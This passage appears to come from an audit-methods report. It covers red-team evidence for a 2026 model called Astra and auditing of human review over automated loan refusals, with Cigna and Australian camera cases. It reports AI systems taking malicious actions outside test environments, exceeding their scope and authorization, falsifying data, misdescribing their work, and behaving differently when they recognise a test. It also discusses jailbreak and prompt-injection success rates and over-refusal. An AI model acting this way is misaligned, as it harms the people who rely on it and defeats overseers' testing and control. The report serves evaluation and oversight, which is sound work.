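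Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components that outside suppliers control, such as the lender's hosted model. The ratings show that practitioners consider the list relevant, but the researchers have not yet tested it in real audits.

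The middle column below lists what an auditor needs to know about a red-team exercise. The right-hand column draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September. It covers four outside firms that looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it is meant to refuse.

| Item | What an auditor needs | What OpenAI disclosed about the four firms |
|---|---|---|
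| Harm sought | The specific outcome, written down before testing | Jailbreaks that unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model capable of the task |
| System tested | Exact version and settings, and which safeguards were on | Astra with its safeguards |
| Testers | Names, skills and access | Unnamed firms with experience of OpenAI's models, which could see the stage at which a safeguard blocked them |
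| Effort | Hours worked and number of attempts | Neither |
| Judging | Definition of success, who applied it and their error rate | A two-part definition, applied in cybersecurity with a standard set of tasks |
| Result | Every success, including partial ones | No jailbreak that met the definition |
| Retest | Results after each repair | A process for rapid repair, but no results from it |

The most serious gap is that a reader cannot tell whether the four firms searched for months or for an afternoon. The result is also narrower than it appears, because the firms could have found lesser jailbreaks that did not meet both parts of the definition.

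OpenAI has a good reason to withhold some details, since an account of a near miss could help an attacker. But the number of hours worked would be of little use to an attacker. An auditor should ask for OpenAI's fuller internal report, the firms' original findings and their contracts. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments.

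Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI does give the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 attacks placed in material the model reads, the kind of attack most relevant to the lender's letters. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For part of its own automated search, OpenAI reports about 200,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, which an auditor cannot convert into a number of attempts.

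### Failures and clean results

A single reproducible failure disproves a claim that a system never does something. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in two of 500 runs. Those two runs show that an explicit instruction does not always prevent such actions. Neither rate predicts how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because the institute deliberately chose difficult situations.

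A red-team test that finds no successful attack is much weaker evidence than one that finds an attack. If 300 random attempts all fail, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1%. But an attacker can try more than 300 times. If each independent attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 22% chance that all 300 fail (0.995^300), but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

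For the same reason, a high rate of resistance per attempt can be misleading. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks delivered through material it reads. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who searched for the weakest scenario would do better than one who kept trying the strongest. In another test, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of a given number of attempts, which better measures its resistance to a determined attacker.

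The 1% bound also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble an attacker's. If the lender's testers sent only typed letters, their 300 failed attempts provide no evidence about scanned letters. And a determined attacker studies each refusal and changes approach, rather than choosing attempts at random.

What a red-team result shows depends partly on the testers' access. Many of OpenAI's internal red-teamers could see the model's reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. This access makes it more convincing when they find no weaknesses, but it also means that outsiders might not have found the weaknesses they do find. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and the company says it has added protections against them.

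In one test, OpenAI planted off-limits targets in very difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warnings that a lack of failures in such tests does not establish how the model will behave elsewhere. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's launch-day summary, reports that Astra is better at respecting boundaries but does not include that warning. An auditor should therefore check the date of any document version a company relies on.

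After a repair, testers should repeat the attacks that worked, try variations on them and check that the system still does its ordinary job. A small retest is weak evidence that the repair worked. If an attack succeeded in 5% of attempts before the repair, there would be a 60% chance of seeing ten failed attempts in a row even if the repair had changed nothing. It takes 59 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

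Stronger safeguards can also block legitimate requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

### Errors in grading

A person or program has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. A name and address in a reply from the lender's model looks like a leak, but the model may have invented both. People can check the reply against the lender's records, but people work slowly and may disagree about borderline cases. An AI grader can read thousands of replies but may repeat the same mistake throughout.

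The testers can correct for these errors if they know how common they are. Let *t* be the true success rate of the attacks, *s* the share of real successes that the grader flags, and *f* the share of failed attempts that it flags by mistake. The observed rate *o* combines correct and mistaken flags:

*o* = *ts* + (1 − *t*)*f*, which rearranges to *t* = (*o* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

In 1,000 attempts, suppose an AI grader flags 60 as successful. On a sample that experts have already judged, it flagged 80% of real successes and 4% of failures. The corrected rate is

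*t* = (0.06 − 0.04)/(0.80 − 0.04) ≈ 2.6%

That means about 26 real successes, of which the grader caught 21 and missed five. The other 39 flags were mistakes.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the grader's error rates are estimated. If the 4% came from 200 failed attempts, of which the grader wrongly flagged eight, the 95% confidence interval for *f* runs from about 2% to 8%. The true success rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 5%. Having a person read all 60 flagged replies would be better, because it removes most of the false positives. The false negatives are harder to find. Someone who read 100 of the other 940 replies at random would have a 57% chance of seeing none of the five successes the grader missed.

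Missed successes also weaken a clean result, just as violations that an auditor fails to recognise weaken a clean sample of files.

When a behaviour is very rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can distort a comparison between models. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and an AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them and by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.05% of tasks, about 27 flags for each model would be mistakes, and the true counts would be nearer 7 and 46. Astra's reduction in misbehaviour relative to Sol would then be much larger than the reported 53%.

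The scoring rule can matter as much as the grader. In a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63%, which is below OpenAI's 80% threshold for concern. It refused or only partly answered another 16. OpenAI also calculated a score that counted those 16 as correct, to avoid underestimating what the model knows, and this raised the result to 90%. Counting refusals as correct is cautious in a test of dangerous knowledge, whereas a jailbreak test would count them in the model's favour.

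### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that also affects bias tests. If it behaves better, the test will underestimate the risk. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognised 90% of the tests, the testers would measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

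Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

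Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute noted that Astra often considered whether its exercises were simulated. If it attacked outside targets only because it correctly judged them to be fake, the 60 failures would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. But the institute did not dismiss them, because in earlier security incidents other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds.

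Evaluators can partly correct for models recognising tests by excluding the runs in which the model mentions one. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded those runs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that recognition explains the improvement, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

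Testers can also make the test harder to recognise by building it from records of real work. OpenAI checked the realism of its replayed tasks by asking another model to pick the real version from each pair. That model chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. The lender's testers could also mix their letters with genuine ones.

### Red-teaming and controlled trials

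A red team can show that a model gives dangerous help, but measuring how much difference that help makes to someone who could also search the internet requires a comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, all participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that represented steps in producing a virus.

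Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of the three core tasks, in advance. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers also disclose that they lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they learned which participants were in which group. An auditor would want any test record to show this kind of change.

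Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its null result is therefore weak evidence, for much the same reason that a clean red-team result is weak evidence when it comes from too few attempts.

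Other measures suggest that the AI models helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is better treated as a reason for a larger trial than as a finding.

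Trials like this one estimate an average effect for a particular group of people. Experts might have extracted accurate and dangerous instructions from the same models that did little for novices, and that would not contradict the trial's result. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and users' skills have changed since 2025.

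The trial also does not test safeguards, because the models ran without safety filters. An auditor should not accept it as evidence that a company's filters work. Red-teaming the complete system is a better way to test the filters, though a trial is better for finding out whether access to a model makes ordinary users more capable of causing harm.

### Whether the results change decisions

An auditor can check red-teaming like any other safeguard, by looking for a release that a company stopped or changed because of the results. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model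 fell short "in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and in how it described its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that internal tests had also found more deception in the model than in its predecessor.

This is good evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI. The company gave up a launch planned for the following month, shortly before its developer conference. But Jain's statement does not include a score or a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set the passing standard before it saw the results. They also cannot tell whether red-teaming or another internal test revealed the problem. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal reported it, so public announcements probably omit some of these decisions.

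An auditor would also want to know whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the models it did release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with known failures. In one test, it tried to get around a barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The decisions may have differed because OpenAI mainly requires a model to be no worse than the one before it. Under that rule, a model could fail often and still pass if its predecessor had been worse. The auditor would need the written release criteria, and both models' results on the same tests, to know whether OpenAI works this way.

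Test results can also change how a company uses a model without stopping its release. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI tightened security even for internal use and paused work that did not comply. An auditor could check the pause against the dates when staff stopped and restarted that work.

The lender can make its launch decision easy to audit by writing the rule for it before the testers start. For example, it could commit that if a leak of a real applicant's data is reproducible, it will delay the launch until at least 59 repeat attempts have failed. The auditor would then compare the date of the retest with the date the model first processed a real letter.

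## Checking recorded human review against the stated policy

The lender also says in its policy that it has "a person check every refusal before we send it". Human review means that a person examines an AI system's output and can change the outcome. The lender's records may show that someone opened a file and clicked a button, but the auditor has to decide whether that amounts to the check the lender promised.

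### Turning the policy into tests

The lender's sentence leaves most details open. The auditor can divide it into six parts and agree with the lender on what each means before opening the logs.

| Part | What the policy says | What the auditor has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | "Every refusal" | Whether an offer of a smaller loan counts as a refusal |
| Reviewer | "A person" | Which staff the lender had trained and authorised |
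| Information | Nothing | Whether the reviewer must read the application or only the score |
| Timing | "Before we send it" | Whether the deadline is when software creates the letter or when it goes out |
| Power | Nothing | Whether the reviewer can approve the loan without a manager's consent |
| Record | Nothing | What the reviewer must write down, such as a reason |

These definitions can change the result. If the lender offered 800 applicants a smaller loan than they asked for and nobody reviewed those offers, it broke its policy either 800 times or never, depending on whether the definitions make such offers subject to review.

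The lender's staff manual may fill some of the gaps in the stated policy, for example by requiring a trained loan officer to read the whole application and record a reason. If the manual doesn't cover a point either, the auditor can use the law and official guidance. The auditor should report breaches of the policy separately from failures to meet these other standards, because a lender can follow its policy fully and still have a poor review process.

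### What the law counts as review

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act cover human oversight of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. Article 14 applies mainly to developers, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), and disregard or reverse any output. Article 26 applies to deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

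Neither article requires a person to check every refusal. The lender's policy is stricter than the Act about which cases people review, but much vaguer about who reviews them and how. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, so a deployer may lawfully delete some logs before an annual audit. None of this binds the lender yet, because these are among the high-risk duties legislators postponed.

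The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and a company cannot avoid the restriction by having someone approve the output as a formality. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on the score.

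The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. A lender that wants to rely on its reviewers should therefore keep evidence of their qualifications and knowledge as well as their decisions.

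The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar test into UK law. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes credit scoring. A lender without meaningful human involvement can still refuse most loans automatically, but it must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A lender that believed its review was meaningful probably has not offered these safeguards, so an audit that finds otherwise could reveal a second breach.

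Under the UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider all available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. The guidance predates the Act and has been under review since the Act passed.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published more practical advice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research:

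- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
- The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate the output.
- The reviewer has agency, meaning real freedom to override the system when appropriate.
- The reviewer has "fitting intentions", such as trying to reach fair decisions and not only to clear a queue.

The EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, so the four conditions are not binding. It also recommends that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. This is a sensible starting point for an audit because the lender must then show that its reviewers did more than accept the score.

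### Matching the logs

The auditor starts from all the refusals, not only those someone logged as reviewed. To check that the list is complete, the auditor can account for every application the model scored. Suppose the model scored 20,000 applications in the year. The lender approved 13,700 and refused 6,000, and 250 applicants withdrew. The remaining 50 may have been waiting for a decision at the end of the year, or the lender may have rejected them without sending a letter. In this example, all 50 were waiting.

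The auditor then uses the application number to match each of the 6,000 refusals with four other sources:

- the letter system, for the time the refusal went out
- the review log, for the reviewer's name and the time of the review
- the access log, which records who opened which documents and when
- staff records, for working hours, leave, training and authority to decide loans.

The counts below take the tests in order, and each refusal drops out at the first one it fails.

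| Test | Refusals that fail | Refusals left | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refusals | | 6,000 | |
| The review log has an entry | 600 | 5,400 | There is no record of a check |
| The review came before the letter | 240 | 5,160 | The recorded check was too late |
| The reviewer was authorised that day | 90 | 5,070 | The lender broke its own staffing rules |
| The reviewer opened the application | 370 | 4,700 | The reviewer probably saw only the score |

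1,300 refusals (22%) fail at least one test, but some of the four kinds of failure are stronger evidence against the lender's claim than others.

The 240 late reviews are the clearest breach, provided that the clocks agree. If the review log runs an hour ahead of the letter system, a review at 1:30 pm is recorded as 2:30 pm and looks too late for a letter sent at 2 pm. If the log runs an hour behind, a late review can appear to be on time. The auditor can find such an error by putting a few test applications through both systems and noting the actual times. The letter system may also record when a letter was created rather than when it was sent. If the software created a letter at noon and held it until a reviewer released it at 4 pm, the review would look late even though it took place before the letter went out.

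A loan officer may still have reviewed some of the 600 refusals that have no entry, perhaps by email when the software was down. Ontario's medical scribe systems had a similar gap because they were not required to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed a note. The auditor should show the lender the list of these refusals and accept other evidence from the time, such as a dated email about the application. A statement that a manager writes during the audit is much weaker evidence.

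The 90 unauthorised reviews do not break the policy as written, because an untrained temp is still "a person". They do break the lender's staffing rules, and an untrained reviewer may not count under the legal tests. The auditor has to compare each review with the list of authorised staff on that date, not with today's list. Staff records can also reveal shared passwords. If a loan officer reviewed 30 applications while on holiday, somebody else probably used the account.

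The 370 applications with no recorded opening are strong evidence only if the software records every opening. If the review screen displays the full application beside the score, the reviewer has no separate document to open, and a missing entry doesn't show that the application went unread. The auditor should watch a reviewer handle a case from start to finish and see which actions create an entry.

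Each refusal is counted only under the first test it fails, so 90 may understate the number of reviews by unauthorised staff. Some of the 240 late reviews may have had an unauthorised reviewer too. The auditor should also run each test on all 5,400 logged reviews and report those totals separately.

### Rereading files and interviewing reviewers

The remaining 4,700 refusals have the required records, but the records could be wrong or the reviews too superficial. The auditor therefore draws a random sample of 59 and has a qualified person reread the files.

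Suppose six of the 59 fail. In four, the reviewer gave "no proof of income" as the reason although the applicant's payslips were in the file. In the other two, the applicant sent new bank statements after the review but before the letter, and nobody looked at them. The failure rate in the sample is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 21%. At that rate, about 480 of all 4,700 refusals would fail, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 180 to 980.

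Adding the 1,300 earlier failures to the estimated 480 gives about 1,780 refusals that lacked a properly recorded and adequate check. That is 30% of the total, with a range of about 25% to 38%. The auditor should show both figures in the report, because the 1,300 come from testing every refusal and the 480 are an estimate from 59 files.

Rereading shows whether the review met the lender's procedure. Whether reviewers would notice a wrong recommendation requires a separate test.

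Interviews help explain the failures and are often the best evidence of how much power reviewers really have. The auditor should speak to reviewers without their managers present and ask each one to describe the last time they overrode the model and what happened afterwards. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A log of such a system would have shown a named person approving each result.

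Performance targets can also weaken review. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and often sent debt notices without adequate human checks. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but internal policies and targets rewarded them for the number they issued. At the lender, the auditor should ask for the reviewers' targets and bonus rules, and check whether overriding the model takes longer than agreeing with it. Reviewers have a reason to agree with the model's refusals if they can refuse a loan with one click but need a form and a manager's signature to approve it.

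The auditor can check what reviewers say about their power by tracing some overrides to the final decision. If a reviewer changed a refusal to an approval on 4 May, the loan system should show an offer soon afterwards. If an overnight update restored the model's refusal, the reviewer did not have the power to change the outcome.

### What timing can and cannot prove

Timestamps can show the order of events and can also show that a review was too short to be real, since nobody can read twelve pages of bank statements in four seconds. They are much weaker evidence that a review was good, because a reviewer can look at a file for ten minutes without questioning the score.

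Batch approvals are easy to misread because the review log doesn't show whether the reviewer opened each file first. For example, a review log might show that a reviewer approved 40 refusals at 11:02. If the access log shows that the same person opened the 40 files one after another between 9:00 and 11:00, the reviewer had an average of three minutes for each and then submitted the approvals together. If the access log shows no files opened that morning, the reviewer approved a list of refusals without opening the files.

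Leaving files open makes recorded review times longer than the actual reviews. A reviewer who opens a file at 12:55, goes to lunch and closes it at 2 pm has a recorded review of more than an hour. If two files are open at once, the log counts the same minutes twice. The auditor can add up each reviewer's recorded time and compare it with their shift. If someone has nine hours of reviews in a seven-hour day, the recorded times are too long.

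Some cases do take only seconds to review. The EDPS points out that confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. A reviewer at the lender can quickly confirm that an applicant is under 18, but needs longer to decide whether a self-employed applicant's income is stable. A single minimum time for all reviews would wrongly flag many quick ones as inadequate. A better method is to sort the cases by type, time a few experienced staff reviewing each type properly, and set a minimum time for each type before looking at the logs.

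Suppose that in 700 of the 4,700 remaining refusals, the reviewer had the file open for less than 15 seconds. In 450 of them, the applicant failed a simple rule such as the age limit, so a short review is unsurprising. The other 250 involved several pages of income documents, and the auditor should examine those closely. The auditor should keep these files separate from the random sample of 59, because they were chosen for looking suspicious and their failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate among the rest.

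An average can hide very short reviews. The lender's team would still average five minutes per refusal if it spent ten seconds on each of 3,000 refusals and almost ten minutes on each of the others, so the auditor should ask for the time spent on every case.

### Cigna's PxDx system

The best-known dispute over review times concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors were using the system to reject bills in bulk without reading patients' files. Policyholders sued Cigna the same year.

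In their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that PxDx identified treatments that did not match Cigna's criteria, and that doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without opening the files. Citing ProPublica, they say the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That would total about 100 hours of review, or two and a half weeks' work for one person.

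ProPublica also reported that a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). A doctor who spent 160 hours that month on nothing but these claims would have had less than ten seconds for each. This calculation is useful because it relies only on the number of claims being right, not on how anyone measured the 1.2 seconds.

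The first plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had an ultrasound in August 2022 after her doctor suspected a risk of ovarian cancer. The scan found a cyst. Cigna refused to pay the $198 bill, saying the scan was not medically necessary, although the plaintiffs say Cigna's own coverage policy describes such scans as necessary for women at increased risk. They also allege that Cigna relied on very few people appealing, and estimate that roughly 0.2% do. If that is right, a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that the denials were correct.

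Cigna disputes this account. It has said publicly that PxDx is a simple tool for matching billing codes, not AI, and that the process takes place after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. Its health plans state that medical necessity is decided "by a Medical Director", and Cigna argued in court that it complied with them because its doctors were the ones using the system.

In 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge decides whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible legal claim, not whether their account is true. Cigna read the plans as allowing an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director ...". Drozd held that this reading conflicted with the plans' plain language and was an abuse of discretion.

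Some plaintiffs could therefore continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under federal employee benefits law, and some with a claim under California's unfair competition law. Drozd dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. Courthouse News reports that the judge also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, whose claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. An auditor would likewise need a record, at the start of the work, of which system handled each case.

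The parties in the case were still gathering evidence in August 2026. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, lists two named plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, but not Kisting-Leung, whose name the case still carries. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses had begun to testify under oath. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of policyholders, with Cigna's response due in January 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

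The 2025 ruling therefore decided what the plans' wording requires, but not what Cigna's doctors did. The 1.2 seconds and the unopened files were still allegations at the time of the August filing. Access logs could do much to settle them. The 1.2 seconds might accurately measure everything the doctors did if they opened no files, but would greatly understate the review if they had read patients' files in another system before approving each batch.

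Cigna could also argue that matching two codes is simple and takes only seconds. That defence is reasonable if the plans promised only a check of the codes, but much less convincing if they promise a medical director's decision about whether a patient needed the treatment. The lender should expect the same problem if its reviewers check only that the score is below the cut-off, because customers will reasonably understand "have a person check every refusal" to mean more than that.

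### Traffic cameras in Queensland and New South Wales

Two Australian states use AI to find drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt properly. Public auditors' reports on both programmes describe several layers of human review before anyone receives a fine.

In Queensland, a private company runs the cameras and the AI. Its staff review each image the AI flags and pass possible offences to the state's revenue office, where two people review each one before deciding whether to issue a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024.

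| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | |
| Reviews by the company's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

These counts are good evidence that people were changing outcomes, because reviewers who approved everything could not have produced them. About 95% of the cases the AI flagged went no further than the company's reviewers, and about 23,000 of those that reached the revenue office did not lead to a fine. But the totals do not show that two different people reviewed each of the 114,000 fines, that both did so before the fine went out, or that the fines were correct.

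The Queensland Audit Office interviewed officials, read documents and analysed data on images, potential offences and fines. Its published method does not include re-examining images or matching individual fines to reviewers. Auditor-General Rachel Vagg told a parliamentary committee that the audit was about risk assessments and had not examined the AI's code, according to the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025). The audit provided "reasonable assurance", which in auditing means a high level of confidence, but only on its criteria for governance, risk assessment and continuous improvement. A reader could easily mistake this for assurance that the human review worked.

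The Queensland Audit Office concluded that the camera programme still needed to assess whether its safeguards, including human review, were complete and effective. The transport department runs weekly audits that compare the AI's results with human assessments. These can reveal errors by the AI, but not if the human assessors make the same errors.

The committee's chair, James Lister, said some of his constituents had a medical reason for not wearing a seatbelt and kept a doctor's letter in the car, which police officers had accepted for years. They were fined after the cameras arrived, apparently because the state now required a different form. A reviewer could correctly see from the photograph that the driver had no seatbelt on, but could not see the letter, however carefully they looked. An auditor who asked what information the policy requires reviewers to have would be more likely to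 find this problem than one who measured how long reviewers spent on each image.

New South Wales began using its phone-detection cameras to enforce seatbelt laws in July 2024. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) presents the programme as a case study of how to manage AI risks. According to the case study, at least three people review each potential offence before a driver is fined, any of them can reject it, and trained officers at the state's revenue agency make the final decision. Drivers can ask for a review or go to court. The case study reports no test of the review records, so it is evidence of how the state designed the process but doesn't confirm that at least three people reviewed each image.

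In the same report, the Audit Office of NSW ran such a test on government purchasing cards. It compared approvals with the rules, using data on 5.7 million transactions, and found two problems that a description of the approval process would not have revealed. Almost 21% of the approvals came a month or more after the purchase, although the state treasury recommends approval within 30 days. Line managers had also approved apparently personal purchases as official spending.

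Auditors could do the same for the cameras. In Queensland, they could check that each of the 114,000 fines has two different revenue office reviewers and that both decisions came before the fine, then re-examine a random sample of the images. They would also need to know whether the second reviewer could see the first one's decision. The EDPS distinguishes a second person who confirms or challenges an earlier decision from two people who judge the same case separately. The log would show two names in either case, but the first reviewer's opinion can influence the second unless they judge separately.

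## Measuring whether human reviewers catch errors

Suppose the lender fixes every gap in its records, and a trained loan officer now reads each refused application and records a reason before the letter goes out. One officer follows this policy exactly, reviews 400 refusals and agrees with all of them. An auditor cannot tell from the review log or the time spent on each file whether the officer was right to agree. The model may have been right every time, but if it was wrong 8% of the time, the officer missed about 32 people who should have had a loan.

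We still need to know how often the model was wrong. We count a refusal as an error if it conflicts with the lender's own lending rules, given what was in the file. This definition doesn't consider whether the applicant would have repaid, which the lender can rarely know.

### Override rate and error rate

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change. Suppose the lender's whole team reviews 10,000 refusals and turns 50 into approvals, a rate of 0.5%. The auditor asks experts to recheck a random 500 of the 10,000 without seeing what the model or the reviewers decided. They find the model was wrong in 40, or 8%, so the 10,000 refusals contain about 800 errors. The experts also recheck all 50 overrides and agree with 40 of them.

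| | Model's refusal was wrong | Model's refusal was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer overrode it** | 40 hits | 10 false alarms |
| **Reviewer accepted it** | 760 misses | 9,190 correct acceptances |

catch rate = hits/(hits + misses) = 40/800 = 5%

false alarm rate = false alarms/(false alarms + correct acceptances) = 10/9,200 ≈ 0.1%

The 8% is a sample estimate with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 11%, which puts the catch rate between roughly 4% and 7%. The sample has to include refusals that the reviewers accepted, because an auditor who rechecked only the overrides would find that 80% were right and might conclude that the team was doing well.

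Other teams could have very different results with similar or more impressive override rates:

| | Lender's team | Team with a better model | Team that overrides at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors in 10,000 cases | 800 | 50 | 800 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| Correct overrides | 40 | 40 | 64 |
| Catch rate | 5% | 80% | 8% |
| Errors left after review | 770 | 20 | 1,472 |

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the measured error rate. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a system with known errors is not reviewing it. This comparison detects passive reviewers well, but the random team would pass because its override rate and the model's error rate are both 8%, even though its reviews nearly double the number of errors.

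Reviewers may miss errors because they cannot recognise them or because they are reluctant to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection task, and the standard measure from that field separates the two explanations:

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. The random team scores 0 because it overrides right and wrong refusals equally often. The lender's team scores −1.64 + 3.07, or about 1.4, so its reviewers have some ability to recognise errors but override only when they are very sure. With the same ability and a false alarm rate of 1%, they would catch about 18% of the errors, making 146 correct overrides instead of 40 and 92 wrong ones instead of 10. The calculation assumes that how suspicious a file looks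 to a reviewer follows a normal curve, with the same spread for right and wrong refusals.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, someone reperforms the work without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. The experts found the 40 errors this way. It's the most direct method, but slow. At 20 minutes per file, 500 files take 167 hours, about a month's work for one person.

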